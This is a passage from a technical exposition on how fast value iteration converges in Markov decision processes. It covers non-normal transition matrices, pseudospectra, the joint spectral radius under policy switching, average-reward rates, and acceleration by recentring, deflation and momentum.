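The corridor's matrix is a Jordan block, a matrix with the same number λ along the diagonal, 1 just above the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A suitable change of coordinates turns any square matrix into Jordan blocks arranged along the diagonal. If every block has size 1, the matrix is diagonalisable. A block of size 2 has rows (λ, 1) and (0, λ), and its kth power has rows (λᵏ, kλᵏ⁻¹) and (0, λᵏ). When |λ| < 1, the extra factor of k delays the decay but doesn't prevent it, because λᵏ eventually shrinks faster than k grows. For a block of size m, the extra factor grows like kᵐ⁻¹.

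This can happen even when the agent can get from any state to any other in one step. Rawat describes such a chain with three states, in which the eigenvalue 0.5 appears twice but has only one eigenvector. The distance from the stationary distribution after k steps, divided by 0.5ᵏ, grows from 1.96 at k = 5 to 12.57 at k = 40. No fixed multiple of 0.5ᵏ can bound that distance for all k, although a multiple of 0.51ᵏ can. Lee and colleagues allow for this by adding an arbitrarily small amount to the spectral radius in their convergence rates when the matrix is not diagonalisable.

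A tiny change in the probabilities usually removes a Jordan block by splitting its repeated eigenvalue, which gives the matrix a full set of eigenvectors. But the first updates hardly change. The new eigenvectors point in nearly the same direction, so the eigenvalues are still misleading about those updates in much the same way.

### Eigenvectors that nearly cancel

If P is diagonalisable, we can write it as UDU⁻¹, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and D has the eigenvalues on its diagonal. In Pᵏ each U⁻¹ cancels the U that follows it, leaving UDᵏU⁻¹. In the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm this gives

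‖(γP)ᵏ‖ ≤ κ(U) ρ(γP)ᵏ, where κ(U) = ‖U‖ ‖U⁻¹‖.

The condition number κ(U) of the eigenvector matrix U is at least 1, and it is large when some eigenvectors are nearly linear combinations of the others. A modest error can then be the sum of two large modes that nearly cancel. If one mode decays faster than the other, they stop cancelling and the error can grow.

A matrix A is normal if AAᵀ = AᵀA. Normal matrices have a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so when these are scaled to length 1, the eigenvector matrix has condition number 1 in the Euclidean norm, and ‖Aᵏ‖ = ρ(A)ᵏ for every k ≥ 1. Embree (2022) likewise notes that, in iterative methods for linear equations, eigenvalues alone give accurate convergence bounds for normal matrices but not for non-normal ones.

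Few transition matrices are normal. A normal matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvectors, so the all-ones vector must also be an eigenvector of Pᵀ. The columns of P must then sum to 1, as the rows do, which means that the uniform distribution is stationary. The random walk on a ring meets this condition, and its matrix is normal because it is symmetric. In the two-state example from earlier sections, with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the columns sum to 1.1 and 0.9, so the matrix is not normal. The departure from normality is mild, with a condition number of about 1.4.

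Rawat shows how large the effect can be for general matrices. The matrix with rows (0.95, 2) and (0, 0.95) has a spectral radius of 0.95, but the Euclidean norm of its powers climbs to 15.1 at the 19th power before it falls. A Bellman update cannot increase the error in the maximum norm, because averaging never increases the largest error. In that norm, non-normality delays convergence, as in the corridor, but the error can still grow in other norms.

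### The hub

In the earlier chain where both states lead to state 2, one update increased the Euclidean norm of an error by 27%. With more states the growth can be much larger. Suppose there are 100 states, and every state, including the hub itself, moves to a single hub state at the next step. Let γ = 0.9, with an initial error of 1 at the hub and 0 elsewhere. Every state's new estimate depends on the hub, so after one update the error is 0.9 in all 100 states. The largest error has fallen from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean norm has risen from 1 to √(100 × 0.81) = 9. The norm then shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per update and first drops below its starting value at the 22nd update.

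The eigenvalues of P are 1 and 0, and neither indicates growth. But an error of 1 at the hub equals an error of 1 in every state minus an error of 1 in the 99 other states. These two parts are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and 0 and lengths 10 and 9.95, and they nearly cancel. The first update removes the second part and leaves 0.9 times the first, an error of length 9. The University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction* notes that behaviour in such cases may depend on the "evolving pattern of cancellation" more than on individual eigenvalues. The condition number here is just under 20, so the bound is about 20 × 0.9ᵏ, twice the true worst case of 10 × 0.9ᵏ.

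This is the worst possible result for a chain of 100 states. The Euclidean length of a vector with n entries is between its largest entry and √n times that entry, so k updates can multiply the length by at most √n γᵏ.

### A contraction in which norm?

The hub's update is a contraction in the maximum norm but expands the error in the Euclidean norm. If we measure the error by the sum of its absolute values, it grows from 1 to 90. If we instead weight squared errors by how often the agent visits each state in the long run, the norm of the error falls from 1 to 0.9, as it does in the maximum norm, because the agent ends up spending all its time at the hub.

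The choice of norm matters in practice. Someone who monitors the mean squared error over the 100 states would see it jump from 0.01 to 0.81 and might wrongly conclude that the computation was diverging, even though the largest error is shrinking at the expected rate.

Confusion over the norm can also lead to a wrong explanation. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, study neural networks that simulate physical systems one step at a time, using each prediction as the next input. They trace part of the accumulated error to non-normal matrices that also change from step to step. Penalizing both properties during training made a network slightly less accurate over the first few steps of a wave simulation but more accurate over long runs. The experiment supports their diagnosis, but they also write that errors can grow even when every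 step is contractive. That is impossible if each step contracts in the norm that measures the error, because the product of the contraction factors is then less than 1. Errors can grow only if some steps have a norm above 1, which is possible even when all their eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.

For a chain that never ends, the maximum norm of γP and its spectral radius are both γ, so the eigenvalues give the right worst case for the error as a whole, but they can still mislead about the differences between states. Card shuffling is a famous example. *How many shuffles to randomize a deck of cards?* (Trefethen and Trefethen, 1998) describes the theorem that a deck of n cards takes about (3/2) log₂ n riffle shuffles to randomise, for large n, and that the change comes abruptly. The theorem measures randomness by total variation distance, which also controls the span of value errors.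 This distance stays near its maximum for several shuffles and then falls sharply, whereas the second eigenvalue, 1/2, suggests that it halves with each shuffle. If a game's values depended on the order of the deck, the worst-case span would at first shrink only slightly faster than it would from discounting alone. The change is not abrupt when randomness is measured by entropy.

Trefethen (1999), in *Computation of Pseudospectra*, puts the condition number for a 52-card deck at around 10⁴⁰ in the norm that sums absolute values, the natural one for probabilities. He also shows how strongly the condition number can depend on the norm, using a random walk on the corners of a 40-dimensional cube. Its condition number is about a million in the sum norm but 1 in the Euclidean norm, because its matrix is symmetric.

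### Pseudospectra

Pseudospectra are used to study the behavior between the first step and the long run, which Embree (2017), in *Pseudospectra*, calls the transient regime. For small ε > 0, the ε-pseudospectrum of A is the set of eigenvalues of the matrices A + E with ‖E‖ < ε. In the Euclidean norm, it consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues if A is normal, but it can be much larger if A is non-normal.

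If an agent leaving the last state of the ten-state corridor returns to the entrance with probability p, the eigenvalues λ satisfy λ¹⁰ = p. Raising p from 0 to 0.001 moves all ten eigenvalues from 0 to a magnitude of 0.50, which is 500 times the change in p. In a corridor of 100 states, the same change moves them to a magnitude of 0.93. Yet a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting again has almost no effect on the first ten updates, so the eigenvalues are a poor guide to how those updates behave.

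Equivalently, the ε-pseudospectrum is the set of complex numbers z where the norm of (zI − A)⁻¹ exceeds 1/ε, with the norm taken as infinite when z is an eigenvalue. This definition leads to a test for growth, which Trefethen (2018) states for continuous time in *Nonnormality and pseudospectra* and extends to repeated multiplication. If the norm equals K/(|z| − 1) at some z outside the unit circle, some power of A must have a norm of at least K. This is because (zI − A)⁻¹ is the sum of the terms Aᵏ/zᵏ⁺¹, and if every power had a norm below K, the norm of the sum would be less than K/(|z| − 1). For the hub, z = 1.316 gives K ≈ 5.2, so the test predicts at least fivefold growth in Euclidean length without computing any powers, and the true maximum is ninefold.

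*Transient Effects and Nonnormal Dynamics* (Trefethen and Embree, 2020) treats the subject at length. The best-known application of this analysis is in fluid mechanics, where eigenvalues imply that smooth pipe flow is stable at every speed, although fast flows become turbulent in practice. The analysis is rarely needed for a Bellman update, because the maximum-norm bound already limits how much the error can grow. It becomes more useful when an algorithm modifies the update and that bound no longer applies.

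### Which quantity to use

For the basic update with a fixed policy, the choice depends on the question.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| How large can the worst error be after k updates? | The norm bound, γᵏ times the initial worst error |
| How fast does the whole error shrink in the long run? | The spectral radius of γP, with any error-free terminal state removed |
| How fast do differences between states settle in the long run? | γ times the absolute value of the second eigenvalue |
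| When does a reward first affect a state's estimate, starting from zero? | The number of steps on the shortest path that collects the reward |

The norm bound and the path length apply from the first update. There is no fixed update from which the two eigenvalue rates apply, so they are most reliable when the condition number is small or the number of updates is large.

Path length matters most when rewards are rare. In a corridor of 100 states at γ = 0.9, 56 states still have an estimate of exactly 0 after 44 updates, even though the largest error has fallen below 0.01. If the agent could also stand still for no reward, standing still would have the same estimated value as walking towards the exit in nearly all of those states.

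## What happens when the update also picks the best action?

The contraction bound γᵏ also holds for the Bellman optimality update, but the matrix that acts on the error can change whenever the best-looking action changes. Until the choice of actions settles, no single policy's eigenvalues determine how fast the differences between state values converge.

### One affine map per policy

Take the two-state example again and add a choice in state 2. The agent can wait, as before, which gives no reward and moves it to state 1 with probability 0.2. Or it can hurry, which costs 1 and moves it there with probability 0.9. State 1 still has a single action. At γ = 0.9, the update for state 2 is the larger of

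- wait: 0.9 × (0.2V(1) + 0.8V(2))
- hurry: −1 + 0.9 × (0.9V(1) + 0.1V(2))

Hurrying is the better action when V(1) − V(2) is more than 1.587. On each side of that line the update is affine, with its own matrix and its own reward vector. In general, the greedy policy π takes the action that looks best in each state under the current V, and this policy determines the matrix and reward vector in the update V ← r_π + γP_πV. With m actions in each of n states, there are mⁿ possible policies. Control theorists call this a switching system, and *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) analyses value iteration as one.

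When the values start at zero, the first two updates use waiting and bring them to (1.81, 0.18), as before. The difference is now 1.63, so the greedy policy switches to hurrying, and the third update gives (2.482, 0.482). The optimal values are (8.2, 6.2), so the difference of 2 is already exact, although both estimates are 5.718 too low. The policy never changes again, and later updates only shrink this shared error. Reducing the initial error 100-fold takes 44 updates in all, although the greedy policy is optimal after two.

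### The error still follows a linear rule

Write v for the optimal values. Subtracting them from the update leaves an extra term:

e ← γP_πe + (r_π + γP_πv − v).

The bracket is the change in value from following π for one step and acting optimally afterwards, rather than acting optimally throughout. It is zero in states where π picks an optimal action and negative elsewhere. In the example, waiting once in state 2 lowers the value by 0.26.

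Mustafin and colleagues absorbed this term in their 2024 paper by bounding the new error from both sides. The bracket is never positive, so the new error is at most γP_πe. The update also does at least as well as the optimal policy would on the same estimates, so the new error is at least γP*e, where P* is the optimal policy's transition matrix. Every entry of the new error lies between the matching entries of these two vectors, which makes it a weighted average of them. If d(s) is the weight on the optimal policy in state s, then

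e ← γP_μe,

where μ is a stochastic policy, one that may choose at random. In state s it takes the optimal action with probability d(s) and the greedy action otherwise. (From here on, μ denotes a policy of this kind and not a stationary distribution.)

The rule is exact, but μ only describes the error. The algorithm never computes μ, which can differ from one update to the next. In the first update of the example, hurrying would take the error in state 2 from −6.2 to −7.2, and waiting would take it to −5.94. The error actually stays at −6.2, so μ must give hurrying a probability of 0.21. That probability rises to 0.41 in the second update and to 1 in the third. Lee derives the same rule for action values, using the fact that the error in a state's best score lies between the smallest and largest errors among its actions.

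### Products of different matrices

After k updates, the error is γᵏ times a product of k transition matrices, possibly all different, applied to the initial error. We can't tell much about such a product from the eigenvalues of the separate matrices. For example, let A have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). All their eigenvalues are 0, and applying either matrix twice turns any vector into zero. But B turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), and A turns that into (4, 0), so alternating them doubles this vector's length at every step.

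The joint spectral radius captures this. For a set of matrices it is

lim max ‖Aₖ … A₂A₁‖^(1/k) as k → ∞,

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing k matrices from the set, with repeats allowed. Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced it in 1960. For a set of one matrix it reduces to Gelfand's formula. For A and B it is 2, because neither matrix can more than double a vector's length and alternating them achieves that. In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Vincent Blondel showed that computing or even approximating the joint spectral radius is hard in general.

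In a decision problem, the set contains γP_π for every deterministic policy π. A product of transition matrices is a transition matrix, so its rows sum to 1 and its maximum norm is 1. The product of any k matrices from the set therefore has norm γᵏ, and Lee concludes that the joint spectral radius is exactly γ. Switching between these matrices cannot make the worst error grow, whereas switching between A and B did. But the joint spectral radius gives no faster rate than the contraction bound, because all the matrices share the all-ones mode, which shrinks by a factor of γ at each step, whatever the order of the matrices.

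Lee therefore projects out the all-ones direction. The joint spectral radius of the projected matrices, ρ̄, is at most γ and sometimes smaller. For any small ε > 0, the estimates after k updates are within a fixed multiple of (ρ̄ + ε)ᵏ of values that are correct up to adding the same constant in every state. The stochastic policies μ do not weaken this result, because including averages of the matrices leaves the joint spectral radius unchanged. With two states there is only one difference to track, so each projected matrix acts as a single number. In the example, that number is 0.63 for waiting and 0 for hurrying, so ρ̄ is 0.63.

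The fixed multiple can be large, for the same reasons that a single matrix can take many updates to reach its long-run rate. So Lee says only that the result may guarantee finding the best policy in fewer updates than the contraction bound does.

### The tube around the right differences

The greedy policy can become optimal long before the values converge, because picking the best action requires only limited accuracy. Let Δ be the smallest gap, across all states, between the value of the best action and that of the best non-optimal action. Suppose each estimated action value is within δ of the true value after the same constant is added to every true value. If δ is less than Δ/2, the optimal actions in each state have higher estimates than the non-optimal ones, so the greedy policy is optimal.

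Lee proves that the next update keeps the estimates in this region. An update with an optimal policy turns "true values plus c" into "true values plus γc". It also averages and discounts the deviations, so they are now at most γδ. The region is a tube around the line of estimates that equal the true values plus a constant, and value iteration never leaves the tube once it enters. Outside the tube, the greedy policy may happen to be optimal and then become suboptimal after the next update.

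If there is only one optimal policy, the iteration stops switching policies once it is inside the tube. The error then follows e ← γP*e, and the differences between its entries shrink at Morton and Wecker's long-run rate, γ|λ2|, where λ2 is that of P*. Lee's analysis also covers the updates before the policy settles. If several policies are optimal, the iteration can keep switching among them, and the joint spectral radius of that smaller set bounds the rate.

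Lee tested this on a problem with three states and two actions at γ = 0.95.

| State | Action 1: probabilities of moving to states 1, 2, 3 | Reward | Action 2: probabilities of moving to states 1, 2, 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 |

Action 1 is best in every state, and Δ is 0.402. The optimal policy has |λ2| ≈ 0.562, so γ|λ2| ≈ 0.534. A 100-fold reduction takes 8 updates at that rate, compared with 90 at a rate of 0.95.

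Lee's main run starts with a largest error of 1.33 and uses a tube of radius 0.161. Working through the updates shows that the estimates enter the tube at the second one, when the largest error is still 0.78. As Lee points out, the greedy policy was already optimal at the start, so the run shows how quickly the estimates enter the tube but not how quickly a wrong policy gets corrected. Lee also ran the updates from 12 starting points on a circle around the true values, and the estimates again moved quickly towards the line before closing in on the true values. A start at the same distance that makes action 2 look best in state 1 needs just one update to correct the policy.

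In this problem, every action in every state leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of at least 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. This shared part, 0.4 in total, contributes the same amount to every new error and cancels when we take differences. The span therefore shrinks to at most 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 of its size with each update, whatever the policy. From Lee's starting distance, this guarantees an optimal policy after 3 updates, compared with 37 from the contraction bound alone. Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues (2025) capture the same effect in *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* by rewriting a problem so that it has a lower discount factor but the same policy differences. Their method also gives 0.57 here.

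### Good mixing under every policy is not enough

Lee gives an exact condition for ρ̄ to be below γ. For some number L, after any sequence of L policies, any two starting points must share at least one possible destination. Probability theorists call a matrix with this overlap "scrambling".

The condition fails, and ρ̄ equals γ, if even one policy has two closed classes or a periodic closed class, even if no sensible agent would follow that policy. This happens in many ordinary problems. In a maze where the agent may stand still, for example, always standing still makes every square its own closed class.

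It can also fail when every policy mixes well by itself. Suppose there are four states and two actions, and each action leads to one of two states, each with probability 1/2.

| Action | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 |
| A | 3 or 4 | 2 or 4 |
| B | 1 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| B | 2 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

An agent that always takes A, or always takes B, is equally likely to be in any state after two steps. Both policies therefore have a second eigenvalue of 0, and two updates with either one make any error the same in every state. The 14 policies that take A in some states and B in others also have a single closed class without a period. But if the error starts at +1 in states 1 and 3 and −1 in states 2 and 4, an update with A produces +γ in states 1 and 2 and −γ in states 3 and 4. An update with B then produces γ² times the original error. Alternating the two policies thus shrinks the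 span by a factor of only γ per update, however many updates are made, so ρ̄ = γ.

Value iteration doesn't have to follow this worst order. If all rewards are zero, it takes the larger average in each state, and from the same initial error the span falls from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in three updates, even before discounting. Lee also notes that the condition can be stricter than a particular run requires. So ρ̄ below γ is good evidence that the policy will settle early, but we can't tell from ρ̄ = γ whether it will.

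### What the optimal policy alone guarantees

Mustafin and colleagues avoid conditions on every policy by assuming more about the optimal one. It must be unique, be able to get from every state to every other, and have a chain that is not periodic. After N updates, the span of the error is at most γᴺτ times its initial value, for some τ below 1. A later paper by Mustafin and colleagues also allows states that the optimal policy leaves for good, as long as there is a single closed class. This covers the maze with an option to stand still, provided that its optimal policy is unique and reaches the goal from everywhere.

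The proof depends on the weights d(s). A wrong greedy action loses at least Δ, and a loss that large is possible only if the optimal action has a weight of at least Δ divided by the span of the error. Every matrix P_μ therefore contains a minimum share of P*. After enough updates, the errors in all states include a common part from P* that cancels in the span, so the optimal policy's mixing helps reduce the span even while the greedy policy is still wrong. For n states, n² updates are always enough.

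The gain is largest when γ is close to 1. Under the contraction bound, the number of updates needed to guarantee a nearly optimal policy grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Mustafin and colleagues show that, with τ and N fixed, this number grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ). The logarithm remains because a small loss at each step can accumulate over the effective horizon.

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In the example with waiting and hurrying, the later paper's formula gives an extra factor of about 0.99999994 over four updates, beyond the γ⁴ from discounting, but the span actually reaches zero after three. Mustafin and colleagues call the bound conservative, partly because it uses the smallest transition probability at every step and holds d(s) at its initial lower bound, although the weights rise as the span shrinks. In their experiments, the spans fell much faster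 than the bound at every discount factor.

Those experiments are weaker evidence about choosing actions than they appear, because only the random ten-state problem, with one to four actions per state, involves a choice. The nine-state problem has three groups of states with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but its published specification fixes one action per state, so it tests mixing under a fixed policy.

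Mustafin, Colla and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Value Iteration Through Absolute Probability Sequences*, separate the two parts of the error exactly. They average the errors using a sequence of weightings, one per update, because there is no single stationary distribution when the policy changes. The weighted average shrinks at exactly the basic rate, and the rest of the error shrinks faster in a weighted Euclidean norm. Their version moves the estimates only a fraction α of the way at each update, so the basic rate is 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.95 for α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. These partial steps remove any periodicity but slow the discounting.

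All of this assumes that every state is updated at the same time. If all estimates are too high by 1 and only state 1 is updated, its error falls to γ while the others stay at 1, and the span grows from 0 to 1 − γ. Mustafin and colleagues could not extend their discounted result to updates of this kind.

An algorithm can take advantage of early convergence without knowing λ2, ρ̄ or Δ by stopping when the span of the last change is at most ε(1 − γ)/γ, which guarantees a policy within ε of the best. In the example with ε = 0.1, this rule stops the algorithm at the fourth update, while the earlier rule, based on the largest change, stops it only at the 48th. To find the exact optimal policy, Mustafin and colleagues discard an action once its apparent disadvantage is larger than the remaining error could cause. If the optimal policy is unique, one action per state eventually remains.

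### Average reward

At γ = 1, the usual measure of a policy is its gain, the long-run average reward per step. Value iteration still works if the chain mixes, because the differences between state values converge even though the values themselves keep rising by the gain at each iteration.

The theorem in the later paper by Mustafin and colleagues covers this case and shows that the span converges geometrically. Lee and Ryu (2025) prove in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs* that, in the worst case, errors shrink no faster than 1/k. Both results are correct, and they differ partly because the gain can be computed from the estimates in more than one way.

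Dividing the estimates by k gives one approximation to the gain, and the change from one update to the next gives another. In the original two-state chain, where the agent can only wait, the gain is 2/3. When the estimates start at zero, the largest errors in the two approximations are as follows.

| Updates k | Vₖ/k | Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.111 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

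The first approximation converges slowly even though the chain mixes quickly, because dividing by k spreads the effect of the starting state over all the updates without removing it. Lee and Ryu show that its rate cannot be better than 1/k in general. The second approximation converges at the chain's geometric rate of 0.7 per update.

Lee and Ryu also prove a lower bound for the second approximation. For any k and any number of states n ≥ k + 2, there is a problem in which the approximation's largest error after k updates is at least 1/(k + 1) times the initial distance from a solution. The problem has one action per state and a single closed class, so the difficulty does not come from choosing actions. The bound also covers methods that combine earlier updates in more sophisticated ways.

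But the hard problem grows with k. It contains two states that are n − 1 steps apart, and no information can travel from one to the other within n − 2 updates, as in the corridor. For a problem with 51 states, the bound applies only to the first 49 updates, by which time it has fallen to 1/50. The geometric theorem guarantees extra shrinkage only after n² updates, or 2,601. That theorem concerns the long run on a fixed problem, while Lee and Ryu's bound concerns the early updates on a problem that grows with the length of the run.

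Mustafin and colleagues also point to the difference between the maximum norm and the span. This difference is crucial for the values, whose common level does not converge at γ = 1, but it matters much less for the change between updates. With a fixed policy and one closed class, the deviations of this change from the gain average to zero under the stationary distribution, so the largest deviation is always between half the span and the whole span. The number of updates relative to the number of states therefore explains most of the apparent conflict over the second approximation.

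Geometric rates for average reward were also already known for problems in which every policy has a single closed class, and Lee and Ryu list such results from the 1970s. The new result from Mustafin and his co-authors is that conditions on the optimal policy are enough.

Those conditions matter. If two states always lead to each other and only one gives a reward of 1, the change between updates alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never approaches the gain of 1/2, although Vₖ/k does approach it. Averaging each new estimate with the old one, giving both equal weight, stops this alternation without changing which policy has the highest gain. Lee and Ryu prove that, on any finite problem, this averaging makes the error in the change shrink at least as fast as a multiple of 1/√k after an initial period. A variant that pulls every update back towards the starting estimates improves the rate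 to 1/k. Neither result requires a unique optimal policy or a chain that mixes.

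## Can the slow modes be removed or speeded up?

The all-ones mode is usually the slowest part of the error. It has the same shape in every problem, so an algorithm can remove it with very little computation. The other slow modes depend on the transition matrix P. An algorithm can use extra computation to find them, or it can change the update to speed up many modes at once. Some of these changes work only if the eigenvalues of P lie in a suitable region of the complex plane.

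### Recentring the estimates

Suppose one update changes every estimate by at least a and at most b. Adding a constant to all the estimates adds γ times that constant to the result of an update, so the next update changes every estimate by between γa and γb, the one after that by between γ²a and γ²b, and so on. The remaining changes therefore total between γa/(1 − γ) and γb/(1 − γ) in every state. James MacQueen published these bounds on the true values in 1966, and they also hold for the optimality update.

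The gap between the bounds is γ/(1 − γ) times the span of the last change, so it does not depend on the common level. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, the estimates are about 2.1 too low after 11 updates from zero, but the bounds are only 0.089 apart. The span-based stopping rule in the previous section ends the updates when this gap is at most ε.

Since the bounds show roughly where the true values are, we can move the estimates there at once. Let c be a weighted average of the entries of T(V) − V, with fixed weights that sum to 1. The corrected update is

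V ← T(V) + γc/(1 − γ),

where we add the constant to every entry. In the two-state example, T turns (0, 0) into (1, 0). If we weight the states by the stationary distribution (2/3, 1/3), then c = 2/3, the constant is 9 × 2/3 = 6, and the new estimate is (7, 6). Its error is (−0.568, 1.135), a multiple of (1, −2), so only the mode with eigenvalue 0.7 is left. Reducing the initial error 100-fold now takes 7 updates instead of 43.

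The correction works because an error of x in every state makes T change each estimate by −(1 − γ)x. The correction is then −γx, which cancels the γx that the ordinary update would have left. The all-ones vector now has eigenvalue 0 instead of γ, and the other eigenvalues are still γλ. The correction also works with weights other than the stationary distribution. With equal weights, the first corrected estimate is (5.5, 4.5), which still has a common error. This error now depends only on the differences between the states' errors, so both are multiplied by 0.63 at each update, and the 100-fold reduction takes 9 updates.

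Relative value iteration, which goes back to a 1963 paper by D. J. White, has a similar effect. After each update, it subtracts the estimate for a fixed reference state from all the estimates. This is most useful at γ = 1, where the common level would otherwise grow without limit. In this case, if the chain mixes, the amount subtracted converges to the long-run average reward.

Bertsekas derives the same correction differently. Before each update, his method shifts the estimates along a fixed direction by the amount that minimizes the resulting residual T(V) − V. If the direction is the all-ones vector, minimizing the Euclidean norm of the residual gives the corrected update with equal weights, and minimizing the maximum norm gives the midpoint of MacQueen's bounds. The method also allows other directions, so it can accelerate the Gauss–Seidel version of value iteration, for which the all-ones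 vector is generally not an eigenvector. That version updates the states one after another and uses each new estimate immediately.

### Better values, but the same decisions

Recentring does not help an agent choose actions sooner. Lee (2026), in *Switching-Geometry Analysis of Deflated Q-Value Iteration*, proves this for Q-value iteration, which is value iteration with a separate estimate for each action in each state. Suppose the recentred and ordinary estimates differ by the same constant for every state and action. An ordinary update multiplies that constant by γ, and recentring adds another constant, so the new estimates also differ by a constant. Two runs that start from the same estimates therefore rank the actions in the same way after every update.

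In the previous section's example of waiting and hurrying, both runs switch to hurrying after two updates. The corrected run has the exact optimal values after four updates, when the ordinary estimates are still 5.1 too low. Lee shows that the full error of the corrected run shrinks at an asymptotic rate of ρ̄ or better, instead of γ, where ρ̄ is the joint spectral radius without the all-ones direction. The faster rate is useful if someone needs the values themselves, for example to decide whether entering the process is worth a fixed fee.

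Kolarijani, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-One Modified Value Iteration*, derive a closely related correction from policy iteration. Exact policy evaluation adds (I − γP)⁻¹(T(V) − V) to the estimates. If we replace P with a matrix whose rows all equal the same distribution, the inverse becomes trivial and we get the corrected update, with that distribution as the weights. For that distribution, they use an estimate of the stationary distribution and improve it as they go with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the transition matrix.

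They guarantee only the same rate as ordinary value iteration. That seems conservative for the values, because a common error cancels for any weights, even ones that change at every update. For the decisions, it is the right rate to expect.

### Deflation

Removing other modes requires information about the eigenvectors of P. Lee and colleagues use deflated dynamics value iteration to remove such modes for a fixed policy.

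1. Find the eigenvectors for the s largest eigenvalues (in absolute value). Use them to build a matrix E that has the same effect as P on these modes and, in the simplest version, turns all other modes into zero.
2. Split the equation v = r + γPv into (I − γE)v = r + γ(P − E)v.
3. Repeatedly put the current estimate into the right-hand side and solve for v on the left to get the next estimate.

The solve in step 3 takes little computation because I − γE differs from the identity only along the s chosen modes. Its inverse multiplies each of these modes by 1/(1 − γλᵢ) and leaves the others unchanged. The matrix P − E maps the chosen modes to zero, so their errors disappear after one update, while every other mode still shrinks by a factor of γ|λ| per update. The long-run rate is therefore γ|λₛ₊₁|, the rate of the slowest remaining mode. The method is the recentring formula when s = 1 and solves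 the equations directly when s = n.

Deflation is most useful when a few modes are much slower than the rest. In the earlier example with two rooms and a crossing probability of 0.001, the difference between the rooms took 1,534 updates to shrink 100-fold at γ = 0.999. Removing the two slowest modes eliminates the common level and this difference, leaving only the fast modes within each room.

The random walk on a ring of 51 states has no such gap. Its eigenvalues below 1 come in equal pairs that decrease gradually, so removing each further pair makes a modest difference. At γ = 0.99, shrinking the slowest remaining mode 100-fold takes the following number of updates.

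| Modes removed | Largest remaining eigenvalue | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 333 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 183 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 104 |
| 11 | 0.870 | 31 |

Finding the eigenvectors can take more computation than removing the slow modes saves. Computing them directly can also be numerically unstable, so Lee and colleagues give another version that uses Schur vectors, which are perpendicular to each other and span the same slow part of the space. They compute these with QR iteration, which repeatedly multiplies s vectors by P and makes the results perpendicular. Each round takes about as much computation as s Bellman updates. Their experiments used 100 rounds, so removing five modes would take about as much computation as 500 ordinary updates before the estimates began to change. At γ = 0.99, ordinary value iteration reduces the error 100-fold in 459 updates. The extra computation is more worthwhile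 when γ is closer to 1, when high accuracy is necessary, or when someone wants to evaluate many reward functions under the same transitions.

A version that needs less computation gets the eigenvectors from the iteration itself. After the fast modes have faded, each update changes the estimates along the slowest remaining mode. Once the direction of change settles, the algorithm removes that mode and continues.

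Lee and colleagues tested the methods on a 5 × 5 maze and a chain of 50 states at γ = 0.99, including the computation for the QR iteration. Deflation was significantly faster than ordinary value iteration in almost all cases, and removing more modes improved the convergence rate. They also compared deflation with four other accelerated methods on 20 random problems with 200 states at γ = 0.995. Deflation needed fewer updates than any of them. Measured by computing time, deflation with two modes removed converged slowly at first but then had the fastest rate.

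In the experiments, deflation's time to reach a relative error of 10⁻⁴ stayed low and roughly constant as the effective horizon increased from 100 to 1,000. The rate γ|λ2| predicts this for random problems, which usually mix quickly. The result would not hold for a large ring, where |λ2| is close to 1.

Removing a mode other than the all-ones mode changes the differences between state values, so it could also speed up decisions. But those modes depend on the policy and can change whenever the greedy policy does. When the agent also chooses actions, Lee and colleagues prove convergence only for removing the all-ones mode, which all policies share.

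### Momentum

Momentum speeds up slow modes without identifying them. The heavy-ball method, which Boris Polyak devised for optimisation, adds a fraction β of the previous change to each update:

Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ + α(T(Vₖ) − Vₖ) + β(Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁).

Consider the part of the error along one eigenvector of P, and let xₖ be its size. Subtracting the true values from the update gives

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − α + β + αγλ)xₖ − βxₖ₋₁.

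If we try a solution of the form xₖ = zᵏ, we find that z must satisfy

z² − (1 − α + β + αγλ)z + β = 0.

Each eigenvalue of P now gives two roots, and the root with the larger absolute value determines how fast the mode shrinks. The product of the roots is β, so the larger absolute value is at least √β. For real λ, it equals √β whenever the number in brackets is between −2√β and 2√β.

Take γ = 0.99, α = 1 and β = 0.81. The number in brackets is 0.81 + 0.99λ, which is −0.18 at λ = −1 and 1.8 at λ = 1. Since 2√β is also 1.8, every real eigenvalue gives a rate of 0.9. This equals 1 − √(1 − γ), so the number of updates grows roughly like 1/√(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). The common level shrinks 100-fold in 63 updates instead of 459. (A rate of exactly 0.9 would give 44, but the two roots coincide at λ = 1 and produce an extra factor that grows with k, as a Jordan block does.)

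Momentum also slows the fast modes to a rate of 0.9. In the two-state example at γ = 0.99, the difference between the states shrinks 100-fold in 13 ordinary updates but takes about 44 with momentum. An agent that only needs to rank actions would do better without momentum at this setting.

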